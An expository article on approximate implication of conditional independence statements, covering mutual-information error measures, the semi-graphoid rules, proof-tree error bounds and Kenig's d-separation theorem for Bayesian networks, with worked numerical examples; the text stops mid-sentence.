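# Approximate implication of conditional independence statements

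## What it means for a conditional independence statement to hold approximately

Two random variables A and B are conditionally independent given a third, C, when learning B would not change the probabilities that someone who already knows C assigns to A. Statisticians build models from such statements, and database designers use closely related ones to decide how to split tables. Both prove theorems of the form "if these independencies hold, then so does that one", which assume that the premises hold exactly. In practice the premises usually hold only approximately, and the theory of approximate implication studies what we can still say about the conclusion in that case.

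(A;B|C) denotes the statement that A and B are independent given C, and (A;B) the statement that they are unconditionally independent. Each letter may stand for one variable or a group of variables, and two letters side by side, as in AB, stand for both together.

For example, a survey might ask 1,000 people about two journals, A and B, and record each person's level of education, E.

| Group | Read both | Read only B | Read only A | Read neither |
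|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher education | 240 | 60 | 160 | 40 |
| Lower education | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 |
| Everyone | 260 | 140 | 240 | 360 |

Among readers of A, 52 per cent also read B, compared with 28 per cent of everyone else, so the two habits are correlated and (A;B) is false. But whether or not they read A, 60 per cent of the higher-education group and 20 per cent of the lower-education group read B. Education therefore accounts for the whole link, and (A;B|E) is true.

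### Measuring the error in bits

To speak of a statement as nearly true one needs a number for how far it is from true. Information theory supplies one. The entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

the average uncertainty about X in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time has 0.72 bits, and a constant has none. The conditional entropy H(A|C) = H(AC) − H(C) is the uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows C. The conditional mutual information of A and B given C is the further drop in that uncertainty on learning B:

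I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|BC) = H(AC) + H(BC) − H(ABC) − H(C).

The conditional mutual information I(A;B|C) is never negative and is zero exactly when (A;B|C) holds, so it is a natural measure of error. Kenig and Suciu (2018) adopted it in *Integrity Constraints Revisited*, which first posed the general question of how errors pass from premises to conclusions. This measure also covers statements of the form "A determines B", which hold exactly when H(B|A) = 0, because H(B|A) = I(B;B|A).

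In the survey, H(A) = 1, H(B) = 0.971 and H(AB) = 1.927, so I(A;B) = 1 + 0.971 − 1.927 = 0.044 bits. I(A;B|E) is zero. If the higher-education row changes slightly, to 250, 50, 150 and 50, the statement (A;B|E) becomes false, with an error of 0.0037 bits.

One way to judge whether this error is small is to compare the altered survey with the nearest version in which A and B have the same frequencies within each education group but are exactly independent there. No event's probability differs between the two by more than 0.02. In general, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that an error of e bits means a discrepancy of at most about 0.59 × √e, which here is 0.036. Because of the square root, a small error in bits can allow a much larger discrepancy in probability. An error of 0.0001 bits, for example, still allows a discrepancy of 0.006, about sixty times the figure in bits. Doubling the change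 to the survey row, so that each count moves by twenty people instead of ten, roughly quadruples the error, to 0.0148 bits.

### The chain rule

Most of the bounds in this subject come from a single identity, the chain rule:

I(A;BC|D) = I(A;B|D) + I(A;C|BD).

What B and C together reveal about A is what B reveals, plus what C adds for someone who already has B. To check it, write the right-hand side in entropies:

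[H(AD) + H(BD) − H(ABD) − H(D)] + [H(ABD) + H(BCD) − H(ABCD) − H(BD)].

The terms H(BD) and H(ABD) cancel, and H(AD) + H(BCD) − H(ABCD) − H(D) remains, which is I(A;BC|D).

The identity holds in either order of B and C. In the survey, education alone carries 0.278 bits about whether a person reads A, and journal B adds nothing to it. In the other order, B carries 0.044 bits and education adds 0.234, which gives the same total.

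No term on the right can be negative, so each is at most as large as the left-hand side. An error bound on a statement about a group therefore also bounds the error in statements about its parts. Kenig (2023) points out in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models* that the semi-graphoid rules, the four standard inference rules for conditional independence that are valid for all distributions, all follow from the chain rule and non-negativity.

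### Exact and approximate implication

Suppose a proof derives a conclusion from a list of premises, all of them conditional independence statements. Fix the class of distributions under discussion. The exact implication holds over that class when every distribution in it that gives all the premises error zero also gives the conclusion error zero. The approximate implication holds with constant k when every distribution in the class satisfies

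error of the conclusion ≤ k × premise error,

where the premise error is the sum of the errors of all the premises.

The same k must work for every distribution in the chosen class. For any single distribution with a positive premise error, some k works, so the bound would be trivial if k could depend on the distribution. A bound over a large class also holds over any smaller class within it. But some rules hold only for strictly positive distributions, which give every combination of values a probability above zero, and for these rules no bound can hold over all distributions.

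An approximate implication always entails the exact one, because if the premise error is zero, the conclusion's error is at most k × 0 = 0. The converse is more interesting, and Kenig and Suciu call it the relaxation problem. An exact implication constrains only distributions whose premise error is exactly zero, so it doesn't constrain one whose error is a millionth of a bit.

The simplest case goes well. Let the premises be (A;B) and (A;C|B), and the conclusion (A;C). By the chain rule,

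I(A;C) ≤ I(A;BC) = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B),

so the conclusion holds with constant 1. If the premises have errors of 0.01 and 0.02 bits, the conclusion's error is at most 0.03.

The constant in this bound cannot be reduced. If C is an exact copy of B, then I(A;C|B) = 0, since B determines C, and I(A;C) = I(A;B), so the conclusion's error equals that of the premise (A;B). If B is a constant instead, the conclusion's error equals that of the premise (A;C|B). The bound can also be very loose, since in some distributions I(A;C|B) is one bit even though A and C are exactly independent.

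The standard example of such a distribution is three-bit parity. Toss two fair coins, X and Y, and let Z be 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. The four possible outcomes for XYZ are 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with probability 1/4. Every single variable has an entropy of 1 bit. Every pair has 2 bits, and so does the triple, because any two of the variables fix the third. Hence

I(X;Y) = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0,

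I(X;Y|Z) = 2 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 1.

Two independent variables can become dependent once a third is known, so (X;Y) does not imply (X;Y|Z). In the parity example, X and Y are independent, but given Z, X determines Y. Two dice are likewise independent until we learn that their sum is even, after which an odd number on one means an odd number on the other. Conversely, (X;Y|Z) does not imply (X;Y), as the journal survey showed. (X;Y) and (X;Z) together also do not imply (X;YZ), because in the parity example X is independent of Y and of Z, but Y and Z together determine X.

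In each of these failures the premise error is zero and the conclusion's error is positive, so no constant multiple of the first can bound the second. An error bound therefore requires the exact implication to be valid, and testing a few toy examples is a poor way to check that. Kenig and Suciu note that the inequality I(X;Y|Z) ≤ I(X;Y) holds for every distribution with just two equally likely outcomes, so someone who tested only those would wrongly conclude that (X;Y) implies (X;Y|Z), with constant 1.

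### Why the premises are never exact

Independence statements reach a proof by two main routes, and neither delivers them exactly.

Conditional independence can be approximate because it is estimated from data. If you toss two fair coins 1,000 times, the mutual information computed from the counts will average about 0.0007 bits, even though the coins are independent. It would be exactly zero only if the counts balanced exactly. A real dependence of about that size would look much the same, which is a worse problem. Graphical-model researchers use the term *faithlessness* for independencies in a distribution that its graph does not show. *Faithlessness in Gaussian graphical models* (2024) repeats a familiar criticism of work on the subject, that finite samples cannot separate near conditional independence from the exact kind. Yet almost every known method for learning the structure of a graphical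 model starts, as Kenig observes, from independencies extracted from data.

Databases have changed in the same way. Traditionally, an administrator declared the constraints on a table and the system enforced them. Many applications now mine the constraints from the data instead, for instance to find and correct inconsistent entries, and Kenig and Suciu give this as their reason for studying relaxation. For example, suppose the postcode should determine the town in a table of 10,000 addresses. If the only error is one wrong town among the 100 rows for some postcode, the conditional entropy of town given postcode is 0.0008 bits instead of zero. Theorems that assume the postcode determines the town, read literally, then do not apply to this table.

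Approximate independence also arises when a modeller assumes that a hidden variable explains all the correlation between two observed ones, knowing that it explains only most of it. Some definitions allow for this error. *Natural Latents* (2025), a paper on hidden variables that remain stable across different models of the same observations, counts a distribution as satisfying a graph to within ε if its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the factorization that the graph prescribes is at most ε. This divergence measures, in bits, how far one distribution is from another. When the graph has one hidden variable with arrows to two observed variables, the divergence equals the conditional mutual information of the observed variables given the hidden one, so the two ways of measuring error agree.

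### What a search for a bound can turn up

Someone who takes a valid exact implication and looks for its approximate version will end up in one of four positions.

Ideally, the constant does not depend on the number of variables. Kenig (2021), in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation*, proved that this is the case for Bayesian networks, which are directed graphs whose missing arrows encode independencies. Any independence read off such a graph holds with constant 1 relative to the list of statements that defines the network, so its error is at most the sum of the errors of those statements. That sum can still be large, since a hundred premises with errors of 0.001 bits each allow an error of 0.1 bits in the conclusion.

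Sometimes the constant grows with the number of variables. If every premise is marginal, meaning that it conditions on nothing, the constant Kenig established in 2023 is the size of the smaller of the two groups of variables that the conclusion relates. For two groups of five variables it is five, and with n variables it never exceeds n/2. For implications that follow from the basic inequalities of entropy alone, Kenig and Suciu prove that a constant always exists, but their general upper bound on it grows much faster. It is (2ⁿ)!, which already exceeds 20 trillion for four variables. The best constant for a particular implication may be far smaller, but it has to be found separately.

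Some implications hold exactly for every distribution, yet no constant multiple of the premise error bounds the conclusion's error. Kenig and Suciu give an example with four variables, adapted from earlier work by Kaced and Romashchenko, in which the premise error shrinks like the square of the conclusion's error, so the ratio of the conclusion's error to the premise error grows without limit. This implication still has a bound, though not one that is linear in the premise error. For any tolerance ε above zero, there is a multiplier λ such that the conclusion's error is at most λ times the premise error plus ε times the joint entropy of all the variables, and λ may grow as ε shrinks. *Applications of Information Inequalities to Database Theory Problems* (2023) is therefore a little too strong in concluding that an exact proof of this kind becomes useless once the data violate one assumption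 even slightly, as a later theorem in the same work shows.

For some implications, small errors in the premises do not guarantee a small error in the conclusion. The intersection property, which holds for strictly positive distributions but not in general, is an example. Kenig constructed strictly positive distributions in which the errors of both premises go to zero while the error of the conclusion approaches one bit. These distributions converge to one in which the three variables are copies of the same fair bit. The limit is not strictly positive, so the property is not guaranteed to hold there, but strictly positive distributions can come arbitrarily close to it.

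## Adding up errors in a proof that uses the semi-graphoid rules

Each of the four semi-graphoid rules corresponds to an inequality or an equation between conditional mutual informations. If a proof uses only these rules, we can therefore calculate a bound on the error in its conclusion from the errors in its premises. The intersection property has no error bound because it has no corresponding inequality.

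### The four rules and what each does to the error

Here X, Y, W and Z stand for separate groups of variables, and Z may be empty.

- Symmetry: from (X;Y|Z) infer (Y;X|Z). The two errors are equal.
- Decomposition: from (X;YW|Z) infer (X;Y|Z), with I(X;Y|Z) ≤ I(X;YW|Z).
- Weak union: from (X;YW|Z) infer (X;W|YZ), with I(X;W|YZ) ≤ I(X;YW|Z).
- Contraction: from (X;Y|Z) and (X;W|YZ) infer (X;YW|Z), with I(X;YW|Z) = I(X;Y|Z) + I(X;W|YZ).

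The rules go back to Dawid (1979), who used a few simple properties of conditional independence as a framework for much of statistical inference in *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory*. He stated decomposition, weak union and contraction as a single rule, according to Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989) in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*. They credit Pearl and Verma with the name "semi-graphoid", and Pearl and Paz with "graphoid", the name for the system that also includes the intersection property. Spohn, in *On the Properties of Conditional Independence*, credits Pearl and Paz with the names of the individual rules as well. Pearl and colleagues explain that, under weak union and contraction, learning an irrelevant fact should not change which other facts are relevant.

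The equation listed under contraction is the chain rule. Decomposition drops its last term, and weak union drops the one before it. *Causal DAG Summarization (Full Version)* (2025) sums up the rules as an equivalence: the left side is zero if and only if both terms on the right are zero. The equation also covers errors that aren't zero, since the error on the left is the sum of the two terms on the right.

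Decomposition and weak union can give error bounds well above the actual error. In the journal survey, decomposition from (A;BE) to (A;B) guarantees an error of at most 0.278 bits, while the actual error is 0.044 bits.

### Counting the leaves

The error of a conclusion can be bounded by drawing its proof as a tree, with the conclusion at the root and the premises at the leaves. Every statement below the leaves follows by one rule from the statement or statements directly above it. A premise that the proof uses twice appears on two leaves. Each leaf is labelled with its premise's error, and the other labels are worked out from the leaves to the root. Symmetry, decomposition and weak union leave the number unchanged, and contraction adds the numbers of the two statements it combines. The number at the root is an upper bound on the conclusion's error.

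Since contraction is the only rule that combines two branches, the number at the root is simply the sum over all the leaves. If the premises have errors e₁, e₂ and so on, and the proof uses them m₁, m₂, … times, then

error of the conclusion ≤ m₁e₁ + m₂e₂ + …

The approximate implication therefore holds with a constant equal to the largest number of times the proof uses any one premise. If the proof uses every premise once, the constant is 1. Proof trees are finite, so every implication with a semi-graphoid proof has a finite constant.

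A written proof can derive a lemma once and cite it many times, but the tree repeats the lemma's whole derivation for every citation. If a proof has ten lemmas in a row, and each one after the first uses the previous one twice, a premise of the first lemma can appear on 512 leaves.

The argument needs only the chain rule and the fact that errors are never negative. When the chain rule is inexact, each step also adds to the error bound. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, proves versions of the four rules for individual strings of bits, where the information in a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If the premises of a contraction have errors k and l, the conclusion's error is at most k + l + c log(n + 2), where n is the total length of the strings and c is a constant. Decomposition and weak union also add a logarithmic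 term. So even if the premises have zero error, the bound on the conclusion's error is small but positive, and it grows with the number of steps.

### Charging one premise twice

Leaf counting gives a valid upper bound on the error, but the bound is often larger than necessary. Suppose (X;YW|Z) has an error of 0.03 bits. Decomposition gives (X;Y|Z) and weak union gives (X;W|YZ), each with an error of at most 0.03. Contraction then combines these to recover (X;YW|Z), but with a bound of 0.06, twice the premise's original error.

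Both intermediate bounds are correct, but they can't both be tight. By the chain rule, the errors of the two parts add up to exactly 0.03, so if one part has an error of 0.02, the other has 0.01. The tree loses this information because it bounds each part separately.

A proof that derives two statements from one premise can count the premise's error just once if the statements are terms of the same chain-rule expansion. For example, (X;Y|Z) and (X;W|YZ) both follow from (X;YW|Z), and I(X;YW|Z) = I(X;Y|Z) + I(X;W|YZ). A proof that uses (X;Y|Z) and (X;W|Z) may have to count the error twice, because they aren't terms of the same expansion. If Y and W are both copies of a fair coin X, then I(X;YW) is 1 bit, but I(X;Y) and I(X;W) add up to 2 bits. The same problem arises with (X;Y|WZ) and (X;W|YZ). When X, Y and W are the three bits of the parity example, I(X;YW), I(X;Y|W) and I(X;W|Y) all equal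 1 bit.

### A four-step derivation with numbers

Let X be a fair coin, and let Y be a second coin that agrees with it 56 per cent of the time. Two observers, W and V, each report whether X and Y agree. Each report is right 56 per cent of the time, and the observers make their mistakes independently of each other. Everything here is only slightly dependent on everything else. The premises are

(X;Y), with an error of 0.0104 bits, and

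(XY;WV), with an error of 0.0204 bits.

We want to prove (X;YWV), which means that X is independent of Y, W and V jointly. One natural proof adds the observers one at a time.

1. From (XY;WV), decomposition removes V and weak union moves Y behind the bar. This gives (X;W|Y), with an error of at most 0.0204.
2. Contraction joins (X;Y) and (X;W|Y) into (X;YW), with an error of at most 0.0104 + 0.0204 = 0.0308.
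3. From (XY;WV) again, two uses of weak union move W and Y behind the bar. This gives (X;V|YW), with an error of at most 0.0204.
4. Contraction joins (X;YW) and (X;V|YW) into (X;YWV), with an error of at most 0.0308 + 0.0204 = 0.0512.

Symmetry adds no error and lets us apply weak union on either side of the semicolon. The premise (XY;WV) appears at two leaves of the proof tree, so the tree gives a constant of 2.

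For a tighter count, break the repeated premise into its smallest parts. Kenig observes that the chain rule splits any statement relating a group of p variables to a group of q variables into at most p × q statements between single variables. For (XY;WV) there are four:

I(XY;WV) = I(Y;W) + I(Y;V|W) + I(X;W|Y) + I(X;V|YW).

Step 1 uses the third term of this sum and step 3 uses the fourth. Because these are separate terms of the same sum, together they contribute at most 0.0204 bits, instead of the 0.0408 counted in the tree. The conclusion's error is then at most 0.0104 + 0.0204 = 0.0308 bits, and the constant falls from 2 to 1.

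No other way of counting the errors could give a smaller bound here, because the conclusion's error in this example is exactly 0.0308. Y is independent of the two observers' reports, even taken together, so I(Y;W) and I(Y;V|W) are zero. The remaining terms are 0.0103 and 0.0101, and the proof uses both in full.

Pearl and colleagues list the whole inference as a single rule called mixing, in which (X;Y) and (XY;W) together imply (X;YW). Treating the pair WV as one group and applying mixing once would have given the bound of 0.0308. A proof that handles variables in groups tends to have fewer leaves than one that handles them one at a time.

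When the grouping isn't obvious, it helps to keep the errors as symbols throughout the proof and substitute the numbers at the end, because the sum 0.0204 + 0.0204 doesn't show that both figures have the same source. In a long proof the grouping is hard to find by eye, but a linear program can find the best constant.

### How errors build up over many premises

Variables X₁, …, Xₙ are jointly independent when the probability of any combination of values is the product of the separate probabilities. A common way to prove this is to add one variable at a time, showing that X₂ is independent of X₁, that X₃ is independent of X₁X₂, and so on up to Xₙ. The usual measure of the error in the conclusion is the total correlation,

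T = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁…Xₙ),

which is zero exactly when the variables are jointly independent. It also caps the error of every independence statement one could make about separate groups of these variables.

*Measuring Dependence with Matrix-based Entropy Functional* (2021) rewrites T as the sum of H(Xᵢ) − H(Xᵢ|X₁…Xᵢ₋₁) over all variables. Each term is the mutual information between a variable and all its predecessors, which is the error of one premise. The premise errors add up to exactly T, so twenty premises with errors of 0.005 bits each give a total error of 0.1 bits.

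The order of assembly doesn't change this total. *Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2020) proves that the total correlation of a group equals the sum of the total correlations of its two parts plus the mutual information between them. Dividing the variables into halves, then quarters, and so on therefore changes the individual errors but not their sum, T, and still takes one premise fewer than there are variables.

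Adding errors in bits and converting only the total to a probability gives a tighter bound than converting each error first. By Pinsker's inequality, an error of 0.005 bits allows a discrepancy of about 0.042 in the probability of any event. Adding twenty such discrepancies gives 0.83, which guarantees almost nothing. Adding the twenty errors in bits gives 0.1, which converts to a discrepancy of 0.19. For n equal errors, the allowed discrepancy grows like √n when the errors are added in bits and like n when each is converted first.

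The choice of premises also matters, even between logically equivalent lists. Guo, Yeung and Guo (2026), in *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence*, give two lists that express the joint independence of three variables. If we leave out the variable that they condition on throughout, one list is (X₁;X₂X₃) and (X₂;X₃), and the other is (X₁;X₂X₃) and (X₂;X₃|X₁). The premise error equals T for the first list, but T can be twice the premise error for the second. For example, T is 3 − 1 = 2 bits for three copies of one fair coin flip. I(X₁;X₂X₃) and I(X₂;X₃) are each 1 bit, but I(X₂;X₃|X₁) is zero because X₁ determines the other two variables.

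Testing the variables only in pairs isn't enough. Guo and colleagues note that joint independence implies pairwise independence but not the reverse. In the parity example, all three pairwise errors are zero while T is 1 bit.

### Common mistakes

The most tempting rule that isn't on the list is composition: from (X;Y|Z) and (X;W|Z) infer (X;YW|Z). It looks like decomposition run backwards, or like contraction with a careless second premise. Contraction needs (X;W|YZ), and the parity example shows that (X;W|Z) won't do in its place. The proof can be mended with an extra premise, because the chain rule gives

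I(X;YW|Z) ≤ I(X;Y|Z) + I(X;W|Z) + I(Y;W|XZ).

Someone who can also show that Y and W are nearly independent given X and Z may therefore use composition with constant 1.

Composition is valid for variables with a joint normal distribution, which is perhaps why people use it. Even for these variables, small errors in the premises put no bound on the error in the conclusion. Let X and Y be independent standard normal variables and let W = Y + 0.01X. The error of (X;Y) is zero and that of (X;W) is about 0.00007 bits, yet Y and W together determine X exactly, since X = 100(W − Y). The intersection property is also outside the four rules.

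The other common mistake is to round a small error down to zero partway through a long proof. Suppose X is a fair coin and we have 201 readings of it, each of which matches X 56 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes. Given the earlier readings, each new one adds at most 0.0104 bits of information about X. If we call that zero and apply contraction 200 times, we conclude that X is independent of all the readings together, but a majority vote among them matches X about 96 per cent of the time.

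Keeping the errors would have avoided this. They sum to 201 × 0.0104 = 2.09 bits, and X has only 1 bit of entropy, so the bound doesn't rule out that the readings determine X completely. To guarantee an error below 0.1 bits in a conclusion drawn from 201 premises with equal errors, each used once, we would need each premise to have an error below about 0.0005 bits.

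## Reading approximate independencies off a Bayesian network

A mechanical test on the graph of a Bayesian network shows whether a conditional independence statement follows from the statements that define the network. If it does, its error is at most the total error of those defining statements, so there is no need to find a proof and count its leaves.

### The recursive basis

A Bayesian network is a graph whose vertices are random variables, with arrows between some of them and no directed cycles. If an arrow runs from U to V, U is a parent of V. The descendants of V are the variables we can reach from V by following arrows, and its ancestors are the variables from which we can reach V.

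Suppose snow (N) and strikes (S) can each delay a train (T), snow can also close the school (K), and a delayed train makes a commuter miss her meeting (M). The network's arrows are N → T, S → T, N → K and T → M.

We can always list the variables in an order in which every arrow points forwards, such as S, N, T, K, M. In any distribution, the probability of a full set of values is a product with one factor per variable: the probability of its value given the values of everything before it in the list. The network stands for a simpler product, in which each factor depends only on the parents:

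p(s, n, t, k, m) = p(s) p(n) p(t|s, n) p(k|n) p(m|t).

The two products agree exactly when each variable is independent of its other predecessors given its parents. These statements make up the recursive basis of the network. In the example there are three:

- (N;S), since N has no parents;
- (K;ST|N), since the only parent of K is N;
- (M;SNK|T), since the only parent of M is T.

S adds no statement because it comes first, and T adds none because all its predecessors are its parents.

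### d-separation

Many other independencies follow from these three, and d-separation is a way to find them by looking at the graph. A trail is a route between two variables that may run along the arrows or against them. A variable on a trail is a collider if the arrows on both sides of it point into it, as T is on the trail S → T ← N. A set of variables C blocks a trail if

- some variable on the trail that isn't a collider belongs to C, or
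- some collider on the trail is outside C and has no descendant in C.

C d-separates A from B if it blocks every trail between them.

The only trail from strikes to school closures is S → T ← N → K. If we know nothing, the collider T blocks it, so (S;K) follows. If we know that the commuter missed her meeting, the trail is open, because M is a descendant of T. Intuitively, a missed meeting suggests a late train, and if the school is open, snow is a less likely cause and a strike a more likely one. Knowing N as well blocks the trail again, so (S;K|MN) follows too.

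According to Kenig, who draws on work by Geiger, Pearl and others, d-separation finds exactly the statements that the semi-graphoid rules can derive from the recursive basis. Counting the leaves of such a derivation would therefore give each d-separation some finite constant. The proof of (S;K) is short. Decomposition turns (K;ST|N) into (K;S|N), contraction with (N;S) gives (S;NK), and decomposition gives (S;K). This proof uses each of its two premises once, so the constant is 1. In a larger graph, a proof may use the same premise many times.

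### The diagram error

People usually draw a Bayesian network to define a distribution. Here we instead need to take the distribution as given and treat the network as a claim about it, which can be approximately true, as in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, a post on combining such diagrams.

Let P be the actual distribution and Q its factorization along the network, which means that we take each factor p(xᵢ | parents) from P itself and multiply the factors together. The diagram error is the KL divergence from P to Q,

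D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)).

Write p(x) as the product over all predecessors and q(x) as the product over parents. The logarithm of the ratio is then a sum with one term per variable, and the average of the term for Xᵢ is

H(Xᵢ | parents) − H(Xᵢ | all predecessors) = I(Xᵢ; other predecessors | parents).

This is the error of one statement in the recursive basis, so the diagram error equals the sum of the errors of all statements in the basis. *Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2013) gives this equality for any order of the variables consistent with the graph.

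No distribution that factorizes along the network is closer to P than Q. Replacing one of Q's factors adds to the divergence from P the average divergence between the old and new factors, which can't be negative.

The order of the variables doesn't matter either, since Q depends only on the graph. If we list K before T in the train example, the two statements (K;S|N) and (T;K|SN) replace (K;ST|N), and by the chain rule their errors add up to its error.

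Another common list does change the total. It has one statement per variable, that the variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. The two lists are equivalent when the independencies hold exactly, but the second can count the same error more than once. For a network of two variables A and B with no arrow between them, it contains both (A;B) and (B;A), so its premise error is twice the diagram error.

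### The theorem and a short proof

Kenig's theorem is that if C d-separates A from B, then

I(A;B|C) ≤ diagram error,

so the constant is 1 whatever the size of the graph. Kenig first published the result in 2021 and simplified the proof in 2023.

The theorem has a short proof, which starts from a different description of conditional mutual information: I(A;B|C) is the smallest KL divergence from P to any distribution in which (A;B|C) holds exactly. Sutter (2018), in *Approximate quantum Markov chains*, leaves this as an exercise, and Ibinson, Linden and Winter (2006), in *Robustness of quantum Markov chains*, write out the argument. Let R be a distribution in which (A;B|C) holds, so that r(a, b, c) = r(c) r(a|c) r(b|c). Splitting the logarithm gives

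D(P‖R) = I(A;B|C) + D(p(c)‖r(c)) + D(p(a|c)‖r(a|c)) + D(p(b|c)‖r(b|c)),

where the last two terms are averages over the values of C. None of the three divergences can be negative, and all of them vanish if R takes its factors from P. The minimum is therefore I(A;B|C).

The theorem then takes three steps.

1. Q factorizes along the network, so every d-separation holds in it exactly. In particular, (A;B|C) does.
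2. The divergence from P to Q, looking only at A, B and C, is therefore at least I(A;B|C).
3. Looking at all the variables can only increase the divergence, and the divergence over all the variables is the diagram error.

Only one direction of the description is needed, namely that every distribution satisfying (A;B|C) is at distance at least I(A;B|C) from P. By the other direction, when the error is small, some distribution that satisfies the statement exactly is close to P. Ibinson and colleagues show that only the first direction holds in quantum mechanics, where states take the place of distributions. The distance to the nearest state with exact conditional independence is at least the conditional information, but it can be far greater.

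### A message passed along a chain

Four people pass on a yes-or-no message, and Xᵢ is the word the i-th person says. The first says yes or no with equal probability. The second mishears with probability 0.1 and says the opposite. The third repeats the second person's word with probability 0.9 and the first person's otherwise. The fourth repeats the third person's word with probability 0.9 and the first person's otherwise. These random events are all independent.

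We want to treat this as the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄, in which each word depends only on the one before. The recursive basis is (X₃;X₁|X₂) and (X₄;X₁X₂|X₃). Neither statement is exactly true, because of the overhearing.

The third word differs from the second in 1 per cent of cases, so H(X₃|X₂) = 0.0808 bits. Someone who knows the first two words is uncertain about the third only when the second person misheard. The uncertainty is then 0.469 bits, or 0.0469 bits on average over all cases. The error of (X₃;X₁|X₂) is therefore 0.0808 − 0.0469 = 0.0339 bits. Similarly, the error of (X₄;X₁X₂|X₃) is 0.0741 − 0.0422 = 0.0319 bits, so the diagram error is 0.0339 + 0.0319 = 0.0658 bits.

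Every d-separation in the chain must have an error of at most 0.0658 bits. Four of them have these actual errors:

| Statement | Actual error in bits |
|---|---|
| (X₁;X₄\|X₂) | 0.0656 |
| (X₁;X₃\|X₂) | 0.0339 |
| (X₁;X₄\|X₃) | 0.0319 |
| (X₂;X₄\|X₃) | 0.0001 |

The theorem gives the same bound for every conditional independence statement we read off the graph. The bound is nearly exact for (X₁;X₄|X₂) and hundreds of times too large for (X₂;X₄|X₃).

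We can tighten the bound by trimming the graph. If a variable has no children and the statement doesn't mention it, deleting it opens no trails and removes its premise from the sum. We can repeat this until only the variables in the statement and their ancestors remain. For (X₁;X₃|X₂) this deletes X₄, and the bound falls from 0.0658 to 0.0339, which equals the actual error. In the train example, the bound on (S;K) doesn't depend on how well the network describes trains or meetings.

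The diagram error also limits how far the network's predictions can be from the true probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, a diagram error of 0.0658 bits means that the predicted probability of any event is off by at most about 0.15. The fourth person's word matches the first person's in 91.9 per cent of cases, while the factorization along the chain predicts 88.5 per cent, a difference of 0.034.

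### Kenig's proof and the I-measure

The short proof requires P to be a probability distribution, but Kenig's proof uses only the Shannon inequalities, which follow from conditional entropies and conditional mutual informations being non-negative. It therefore applies to every polymatroid, meaning any assignment of numbers to sets of variables that obeys these inequalities, whether or not it comes from a distribution. This generality helps when we search for constants by computer, because the Shannon inequalities are much easier to handle than the exact set of possible entropies.

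Kenig's proof uses Yeung's I-measure, which represents information quantities as a measure on sets. Each variable X has a set m(X) with measure H(X). The measure of m(X) ∪ m(Y) is H(XY), and the measure of m(X) ∩ m(Y) is I(X;Y). Conditioning on Z removes m(Z), so I(X;Y|Z) is the measure of the part of m(X) ∩ m(Y) outside m(Z). The chain rule follows from splitting a region into two disjoint parts and adding their measures.

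This resembles an ordinary Venn diagram, and for n variables it has 2ⁿ − 1 smallest pieces, or atoms. An atom's measure, unlike an area, can be negative. In the three-bit parity example, the atom common to all three variables has measure I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Z) = 0 − 1 = −1. Each of the three atoms that belong to exactly two variables has measure 1, and the atoms that belong to just one have measure 0. The measures sum to 3 − 1 = 2, the joint entropy.

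Approximate implication is nontrivial because atoms can be negative. If none were, a conclusion would follow from some premises exactly when their regions together covered its region, and its error would then be at most the sum of theirs. The region of (X;Y) covers that of (X;Y|Z), but in the parity example the first has measure 0 and the second has measure 1.

The theorem in Kenig's 2021 paper fails because of this difficulty. It states that for a recursive basis, covering is enough to guarantee the bound with constant 1, which is a stronger claim than the one about d-separation. The network X → Z ← Y is a counterexample. The only nontrivial statement in its recursive basis is (X;Y), and parity violates the bound on (X;Y|Z) as before. The claim about d-separation isn't affected, because Z doesn't d-separate X from Y in this network. The 2023 version assumes instead that the exact implication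 holds for every polymatroid, which rules out the counterexample.

The 2023 proof still uses covering, but only to rule out implications. If the premises' regions don't cover some atom of the conclusion's region, we can give that atom a measure of 1 and all the others 0. All the premises then hold exactly but the conclusion fails, so the implication is invalid.

The proof is by induction on the number of variables. Let Xₙ be the last variable in the order. It has no children and appears only in its own premise. Suppose the theorem holds for the network without Xₙ.

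If the conclusion doesn't involve Xₙ, we delete Xₙ from the graph. The conclusion is still a d-separation in the smaller network, so its error is at most the sum of the other premises' errors.

Now suppose that Xₙ appears on one side of the conclusion, which we can write as (AXₙ;B|C).

1. No variable in B is a parent of Xₙ. If one were, we could let it and Xₙ be copies of the same fair coin and make every other variable constant. Every premise would hold and the conclusion would fail. In the I-measure, this distribution puts all the measure on a single uncovered atom.
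2. Let W be the parents of Xₙ that the conclusion doesn't mention. If A and C left open a trail from B to some variable in W, the arrow from that variable to Xₙ would extend it to Xₙ, and the conclusion would not be a d-separation. So (B;W|AC) is a d-separation, and with (A;B|C) it gives (AW;B|C) by contraction.
3. Since (AW;B|C) doesn't mention Xₙ, its error is at most the sum of the other premises' errors.
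4. A, C and W together contain all the parents of Xₙ, so by the chain rule I(Xₙ;B|ACW) is at most the error of the premise for Xₙ.
5. By the chain rule again, I(AXₙ;B|C) ≤ I(AW;B|C) + I(Xₙ;B|ACW), which is at most the sum of all the premise errors.

In the last case, Xₙ is in the condition and the conclusion is (A;B|CXₙ). Since Xₙ has no children, it is a collider on any trail that passes through it, so conditioning on it can only open trails. C alone must therefore also d-separate A from B. By a known property of d-separation, C then separates Xₙ from at least one of A and B. If it separates Xₙ from B, then (AXₙ;B|C) is a d-separation, whose error we have just bounded, and weak union moves Xₙ back into the condition without increasing the error. The same argument works if C separates Xₙ from A.

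No premise is counted twice, because the premise for Xₙ bounds one term and the induction bounds the rest using the other premises. In the message example, take the conclusion (X₄;X₁|X₂). The unmentioned parent of X₄ is X₃, so the proof first bounds the error of (X₃;X₁|X₂), which is 0.0339 bits. The term for X₄ is I(X₄;X₁|X₂X₃) = 0.0317 bits, slightly less than the bound of 0.0319 from its premise. The two add up to 0.0656 bits, the value in the table.

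### When the errors really do add up

The constant can't be below 1. Kenig gives a family of networks in which the bound is exact for every distribution. X₁ has no arrows at all, and every two of the other variables have an arrow between them. The premises are

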